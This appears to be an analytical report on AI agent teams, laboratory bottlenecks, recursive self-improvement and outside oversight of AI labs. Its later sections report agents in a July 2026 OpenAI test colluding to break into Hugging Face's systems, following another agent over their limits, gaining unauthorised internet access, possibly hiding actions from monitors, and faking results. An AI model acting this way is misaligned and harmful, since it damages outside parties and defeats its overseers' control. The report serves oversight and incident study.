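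*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents and four kinds of agent team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. A single agent could take as many steps as a whole team combined. The table gives the average change in performance, compared with one agent, for the best and worst team designs on each kind of task.

| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
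|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Work with typed computer commands | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Planning in Minecraft, by contrast, depends on a sequence of steps. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished the job. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to build the wall, although only the third was needed. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

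Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps, but by their own measure of overhead the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Some of the large gain in finance may therefore come from extra computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for this more directly by giving single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that required connecting several facts. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, teams whose agents worked in sequence averaged 36 per cent correct and single agents 29 per cent. With 500 tokens, single agents were slightly ahead, at 39 per cent against 38.

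Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write from C and pass to each other. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can leave out something useful, but they cannot add information about the answer that was not already in C. A team can still win if C is so long or confusing that a single agent uses it badly. The inequality also says nothing about teams whose members gather new information or test their ideas.

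*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated household tasks. With the same number of calls to the model, a team of AI agents led a single agent by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing as the single agent, both succeeded on 73.9 per cent of the tasks.

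Teams of AI agents did much better in a study of long jobs whose results a computer could score. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to work on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs, writing formal proofs and finding security holes. They used a small open model and compared 100 agents working alone, ten separate teams of ten, and one team of 100. Team members shared their findings on a forum, and the scorer picked the best result from all the attempts.

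Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried one team of 100, the ten small teams beat it every time, by 8 to 30 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, as the quality of ideas did in Miles's model of groups, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ · a_N

where μ is the average score, σ is now the standard deviation of the scores, and a_N is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 was 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, and the expected best of ten teams was 92.1. The team of 100 had only one attempt, so it could not benefit from choosing the best of several.

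Each small team shared discoveries, and the scorer showed which ones worked. The question-answering teams had no scorer, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Teams of ten also did worse when Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning the work. Central control had produced the largest gain in financial analysis, however, so the best form of organisation depends on the task.

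Running more teams brings the same diminishing returns as adding people did in Miles's model, so copying small teams would not keep ability rising fast.

### A lasting advantage or a passing stage?

In chess, human help improved on AI alone only for a time. But the rules of chess define a win, whereas people in firms decide which products to make and whether a result is good enough. AI might learn to predict these judgements, but the firm would still need some way to find out what its customers want.

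Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Their company automated code review. To learn whether human reviewers still add anything, such a company could randomly assign some code changes to a person and an AI, and others to an AI alone, then count the failures over the following years. The human contribution would look lasting if it still prevented faults after several generations of better models, and temporary if it shrank with each new model until it disappeared.

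Experiments should also compare the team with the newest AI working alone, on long projects and with a sensible division of labour. If teams still did better than either people or AI alone as the AI's lead over people grew, that would be the strongest evidence for a lasting advantage. In software, researchers should also track the gap between commits and releases. If new tools raised both by similar amounts, AI would be removing the human bottleneck.

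Laws, contracts or concern about safety may require a person to approve a decision even if the AI would be more accurate alone, so a firm's employing people to check AI doesn't by itself show that they improve its work. If a firm keeps people only because of such requirements, a change in the rules could remove them from the work much faster than any improvement in the AI could.

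## What limits the speed of an AI laboratory?

An AI laboratory is an organisation of people, AI systems and chips, and the scarcest of these limits its speed. The main views of takeoff differ on whether the limit will be chips, researchers or the organisation's own decisions and reviews.

### Why one slow step holds up the rest

As Anthropic's Claude models wrote more of the company's code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

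speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part now runs. If the improved part takes no time, p/s is zero and the overall speed-up reaches its limit, 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work that now takes no time | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
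| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last few per cent of a laboratory's work. Automating the first 80 per cent makes the laboratory at most five times as fast, while going from 95 to 99 per cent can make it five times as fast again. A laboratory that automated its work at a steady rate could therefore speed up only a little for years and then sharply.

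Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent of code written by Claude does not imply a fivefold speed-up, because the speed-up depends on the share of staff time saved. If staff spent 30 per cent of their time writing code and Claude did 80 per cent of that work instantly, they would save 24 per cent of their time and work about 1.3 times as fast. They would save less if they then had more code to review.

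Laboratories also have to wait for computers to run experiments. If this waiting takes up half the time in a typical project, AI that did all the human work instantly would only double the laboratory's speed.

### How much of the work does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the laboratory divides its compute. To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic used a six-level scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, develop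 and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

Claude also did the classification. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an Italian news article, reports that in July Anthropic sampled a fifth of its activities each week and had a Claude-based agent sort 15,000 tasks. The evidence included internal Slack messages and other work records. A model may overestimate its own contribution, and chat messages are a poor guide to how long a task took.

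Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, Anthropic may not be working 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes time, so the gain from the work that Claude leads must be smaller than the formula's limit. But Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which could raise the total gain above 1.35.

A larger problem is that cheap labour changes how much work a laboratory does. A laboratory whose staff complete 100 tasks a week might have AI do 35 more that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as extra tests and minor tidying of code. AI would then lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, but the original 100 would take as long as before. Anthropic compared its tasks with a sample from January 2026 and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people. This is evidence that its staff had not moved to a new set of tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the AI's work they would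 otherwise have done themselves.

People would become a further bottleneck if they had to watch everything the agents did. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check their actions, usually within seconds, and a separate system passes only about 50 cases a week to people. Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch threats, and it does not replace the human code review that had become the company's bottleneck.

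### What staff and outsiders can tell

Laboratories also ask their staff how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, brings together several of the results. Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure different things, and none measures the speed of the whole laboratory, since a researcher who writes code eight times as fast may not produce useful findings any faster.

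In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Amdahl's law supports this criticism, since a laboratory that had automated 95 per cent of its work could in principle run twenty times as fast.

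Public benchmarks can track improvement in AI models, but Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that they cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic adds that this requires evidence from inside the companies. The paper's example of improvement is CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

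METR has since looked for that evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company's internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Laboratories would therefore need to collect better data even if they gave outsiders more access.

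### Would experiments run short?

Laboratories use much more compute for experiments than to train their finished models. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If AI made researchers plentiful while the number of chips stayed fixed, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

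How serious this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ. (This is not Tadepalli's σ, which compares one research task with another.) A laboratory that minimises its research costs will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute falls by 1 per cent, compute per researcher rises by about σ per cent. If the relative price halves, compute per researcher rises sixfold when σ is 2.58, doubles when σ is 1, and does not change when σ is 0.

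The same number determines what extra researchers can achieve without extra chips. If K is compute for research, L is the number of researchers and the two have equal weight, research effort is

F = (½ · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table starts with K and L both equal to 1 and then increases only the number of researchers.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times as many researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
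|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | none |

Whitfill and Wu put this into a model of a laboratory whose AI can do everything that a human researcher can. Algorithms, A, improve according to

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

where θ is a constant, λ again allows for duplicated work, and φ describes how progress so far affects further progress. If σ is above one, software growth explodes when φ + λ is greater than one, which is equivalent to the condition that r, the returns to software research, exceeds one. If σ is below one, the fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on F, and growth explodes only if φ itself is greater than one. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers would set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

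They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first compared the ratio of compute to staff at each firm with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

For their other estimate, they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading AI models. The number of such experiments a laboratory can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its AI models. This assumption gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

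The two answers differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, but the leading models, and so the experiments that resemble them, need a thousand times as many calculations. Each such experiment then costs a hundred times as much. Over the period, laboratories shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If they were buying compute as such, they spent a larger share on something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if it could easily replace staff. If they were buying large experiments, they spent a larger share on something whose price had risen faster than wages, which suggests that staff could not replace those experiments.

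We cannot tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute from only one firm in one year, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, even though the second estimate is about that number. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two figures may define research compute differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

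The more favourable result is also fragile, because the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below their model's decisive threshold of one, although the margin of error includes one. The historical data are compatible with almost any view of the compute bottleneck.

### Getting more research out of the same chips

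Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around this bottleneck. The first is to use better algorithms to run experiments with less compute. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But this would help only if such experiments were still informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the leading models as much as the experimental ones. If researchers always need to test ideas on models near the frontier, the number of useful tests they can run stays the same.

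Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties before training it, using models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If this worked for every kind of research, a laboratory could run a thousand small tests in place of one large one. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time thousandfold gain does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion unless AI researchers keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. Small experiments can also understate an improvement. Much of the transformer's advantage over earlier designs appeared only at large scale.

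Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments. With plenty of time to think, they could find bugs before a run started, choose the most promising ideas, stop each run as soon as the result was clear, and compare it with everything already known. This seems likely to help, but the gain is limited. If nine tenths of a laboratory's experiments are wasted, perfect planning would make its chips at most ten times as productive.

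Some research needs little compute. For example, developers can often test new prompts, or new software that lets a model use tools, without training a large model. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might also abandon machine learning and design intelligent systems directly, without training. This is their most speculative suggestion, because people tried it for decades with limited success.

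Together these methods might double software efficiency several times, which could be enough for a dangerous burst of progress. They are much weaker evidence for an explosion that continues through dozens of doublings, because a laboratory can make most of these gains only once.

Buying more chips would not remove the bottleneck within months. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, so it would not quite double in six months. Over several years, revenue from better AI could pay for more chips, which could be used to train better AI. This could speed up progress even if software research alone did not, but factories, power supplies and local politics would affect the pace. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition.

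### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating if laboratories stopped adding people and chips. They follow one trip round the loop. Better AI raises research effort, more research effort raises software efficiency, and higher efficiency produces better AI. Progress accelerates if the gain is larger at the end of the trip than it was at the start, or

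(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of ability) × (gain in ability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The paper sets the return to research, r, at one, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. It measures ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where tripling effective compute adds about seven points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

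The actual gain seems to have been smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies in early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers, and one found that it slowed them down. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity grew by an average factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

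Different inputs could reverse this conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, rather than threefold, r roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

An adjustment in the other direction is at least as important, because research needs compute as well as staff. Making a laboratory's staff four times as productive therefore does not make the laboratory four times as productive. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If extra staff effort counts in proportion to that share, a fourfold gain for the staff raises the laboratory's research effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6-fold. This gain averages 3 per cent per point, or 6 per cent if it all came during the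 last eight points. Both figures are below even the lower threshold of 7 per cent, so the evidence, though weak, still favours "not yet".

The feedback should become stronger as laboratories rely more on AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses older estimates which imply that a model one point better is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the old one. On those figures, with r still at one, laboratories would have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI researchers before the loop could sustain itself. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the present share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI on its own coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Chips that run AI researchers cannot run experiments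 at the same time, so a laboratory has to weigh more ideas against more tests.

AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. A computer can check this kind of result quickly, but testing a new design for a whole model takes much longer, so AI may help less with it. If training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, or by slightly less than a factor of two. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

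Such limits could produce what Cunningham and his co-authors call growth spurts, short periods of acceleration that end when the laboratory reaches the next bottleneck. A laboratory in the middle of a spurt might look as if it had begun an explosion.

People still do much of the work that is hard to check, such as deciding which research to pursue, but this may not last. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for models from 2025. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and choosing well at one step is easier than directing a research programme for a year. But if independent tests confirmed the trend, experiments would replace people as the main bottleneck.

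### The measurement that would decide the matter

The most important factor is how much more research a laboratory gets from a better AI model with the same people and chips. A laboratory could measure this by randomly assigning its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others. Every team would have the same number of people and the same compute for experiments. After several months, the laboratory would compare how far each team had reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard.

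If the newer model scored four points higher on the Capabilities Index, it would have to make research about 1.75 times as productive to meet the threshold of 15 per cent per point. A gain well above this, repeated with each new model, would be strong evidence that progress could sustain its own acceleration. A gain that appeared only when teams also had more compute would suggest that experiments are the limit.

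To measure σ as well, the laboratory would need to vary the number of researchers separately from the compute. Cunningham and his co-authors propose a randomised trial, with AI agents in place of human researchers to save money. They also suggest a cheaper survey that would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would probably reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 47 per cent if it is 2.58, and few managers could reliably tell these apart. A tenfold increase would raise it 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold respectively. A laboratory could easily run ten times as many agents for a trial, though it could not hire ten times as many people.

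The trial would slow research, because teams would have to keep their discoveries from each other until it ended. A laboratory racing its rivals might not accept that delay. Publishing the results should be easier, since the laboratory could report the ratio between the groups without revealing the methods they had found.

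## Do organisations add to the danger or help to contain it?

A laboratory that won't slow its research for a trial may not slow it for safety either. But the laboratory would probably be the first to notice if its AI began to improve much faster, and could stop the work sooner than anyone else.

### Competition and restraint

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to drop the unconditional pledge to pause development. If only one company keeps such a pledge, it risks pausing while its rivals continue and overtake it.

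Faster research makes competition between laboratories more dangerous. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses its work. At the usual pace, the rival needs six months to catch up, so the leader has that long to fix a problem and still be first. If AI has made the rival's research ten times as fast, the rival catches up in about 18 days. In a sudden takeoff, a leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore pause only very briefly, even though it may need much longer to fix a problem.

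Weyl, the economist who calls corporations superintelligent, dislikes the idea of an AI race between East and West. According to the Harvard Gazette, he compared it to racing towards a wall, where the winner is whoever swerves. But laboratories disagree about how close the danger is, and each has a reason to change course later than the others.

Competition can also raise standards. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and his company committed to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a laboratory with much the same access as its employees. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman responded by promising the same for OpenAI. However, making such a promise is easier than pausing development, and OpenAI has so far given its evaluators less access than Altman promised.

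### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when its developer releases it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before then, while a company is using the model internally. For example, a model with harmful aims might tamper with the training of its successor.

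The same delay could hide a takeoff from the public. In the earlier example, r, the returns to software research, is 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. If the laboratory releases each model six months after first using it, its software will have become more than 500 times as efficient by the time the public sees the model that started the process.

Outsiders who test a model before release may not be free to report what they find. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

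Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. Laboratories are best placed to measure this, but each may hesitate to publish alone for fear of helping competitors, attracting regulators or damaging its reputation. The researchers suggest that laboratories agree on common measurements, or that governments arrange for them to share the information. Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026, which suggests that a company will sometimes publish before others do.

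Laboratories also have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. But an outsider would need those details to tell whether software research was accelerating.

### Firms that need few workers or customers

Companies depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Employees can reject an order, resign or warn the public, and customers can buy elsewhere. An automated firm would have no human employees, and if it sold mainly to other automated firms, it would need few human customers. It could also move its profits more easily than companies do now to the places with the lowest taxes, because it would not have to stay near a workforce.

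As automated firms spread, capital would become more valuable relative to labour, and people who live on wages would have less bargaining power. Their own governments might support them, but people in other countries could expect much less, since non-strategic foreign aid is consistently below 1 per cent of GDP. None of this requires a sudden takeoff, because automated firms could escape the usual checks over decades without any single change large enough to cause alarm.

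In *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, Davis describes a similar "algorithmic corporation", which runs itself according to a central mission that outsiders may not be able to see. He warns that it could exploit workers and manipulate prices, but he thinks governments have the tools to prevent this if they choose to use them. The firm would still need electricity, chips, and courts to enforce its contracts, so a government could put conditions on its access to all of these. A government that depended on the firm's taxes might be reluctant to do so.

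Weyl objects to separating digital systems from people because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. Staff still supply some of that feedback at AI laboratories. After OpenAI announced its plans for embedded evaluators, three safety researchers it had recently dismissed argued publicly that the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it had dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more cautious with outsiders. A firm without human employees would have nobody to raise such objections.

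### Who noticed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests acted together outside the limits set for them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's longer technical report.

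| Date in 2026 | Who noticed or reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent communicating with others and agents using the internet without permission | The significance did not become clear to those who later led the security response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff | They decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident after agents overloaded an internal service | It repaired the service, and testing resumed |
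| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | It did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Monitoring at OpenAI raised a new alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | It began working with outside investigators in the following days |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. In the example with an r of 1.2, software efficiency would almost quadruple in that time. The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved.

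OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented the break-in. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that models write as they work. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

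Part of the failure was therefore a common one in large organisations, in which one group has information that another needs. More capable monitors would not have solved this without someone who understood the alerts and had the authority to act on them.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also investigated at OpenAI's invitation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI chose the period to examine, agreed seven questions with them and could redact any non-public information. They took no payment, and they judged that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' activity, though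 most appeared to be missing a small part of it.

But the scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so the account of why staff missed the warnings comes from OpenAI alone. The company had reasons to make itself look good, though its account includes several embarrassing details.

OpenAI then began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also set out more clearly who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had existed on 27 June and OpenAI had put that alert in the most severe category, staff would have had to pause the test, because the suspicious activity was real.

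In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations into the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

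### Do AI agents behave worse in groups?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident formed something like an organisation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They divided the work, and one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that once the attack was well under way, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then using the shared channel quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

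This was not an experiment, and the agents that found the channel were not typical. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that went looking for help had often received impossible tasks. Its models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents stuck on impossible tasks might have broken the rules even if each had worked alone.

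The group nevertheless seems to have made matters worse. By pooling their findings, the agents reached goals that a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. One agent hesitated to do something it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Sharing discoveries had also helped the teams of agents that Wang and colleagues tested, so sharing can make a group both more useful and more dangerous.

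Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data, but they had little effect on the outcome. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because its models had learned to cooperate during authorised group work and applied the habit elsewhere. It now plans to train them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

A proper experiment would give two sets of agents the same tasks, instructions and computing power, but let only one set communicate. Researchers would then compare how often agents in each set exceeded their limits, with possible and impossible tasks counted separately. After the incident, OpenAI ran a different comparison and found that its models' tendency to break into the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. If so,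 the conditions a company sets for its agents may matter more than whether they work in a group.

### Who could stop a takeoff?

The possible overseers differ in what they know and in whether they can stop anything.

| Overseer | What it can see | Who can order a halt | Could it act within weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory itself | Everything its staff and monitors record | Its own managers and responders | Yes, if it chooses to |
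| METR's team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | Anthropic | It could give a warning |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Material agreed for each project | OpenAI | They could warn only during a project |
| Auditors required by law | Whatever the law opens to them | A regulator or court, if the law allows it | Probably not with yearly audits |
| The White House accord | Whatever each company shows its evaluators | The company | It adds no power to stop work |

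AI companies have been able to pause work despite competition, at least for a short time and after a public embarrassment. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September the company paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as its second pause in three months. Anthropic also paused some work in 2026.

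During the 11-day September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and then repaired the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no trivial route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood had found a more worrying flaw, which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its public products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when training resumed on 1 October.

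Pauses this short would add little to a hardware overhang. An 11-day pause could be valuable in a takeoff lasting weeks, but OpenAI's alerts cover dangerous actions by agents, not fast progress. If well-behaved agents doubled the efficiency of the company's software every two weeks, they might never trigger an alert.

A laboratory could fix this by deciding in advance how much acceleration would make it stop. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. Anthropic's figure for August 2026, 26 per cent, is about half that, although it may not measure quite the same thing. The managers who set such a limit would still have to obey it when they had the most to lose by doing so.

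#### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Embedded evaluators can at least tell others what managers would rather keep quiet. Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk staff have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

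METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has more reason than most to care what laboratories do with their agents.

OpenAI began with shorter and narrower projects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for faults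 such as deception and manipulation.

These projects may find serious problems, but they have much less access than Altman promised. thezvi points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the most likely to show the start of a takeoff.

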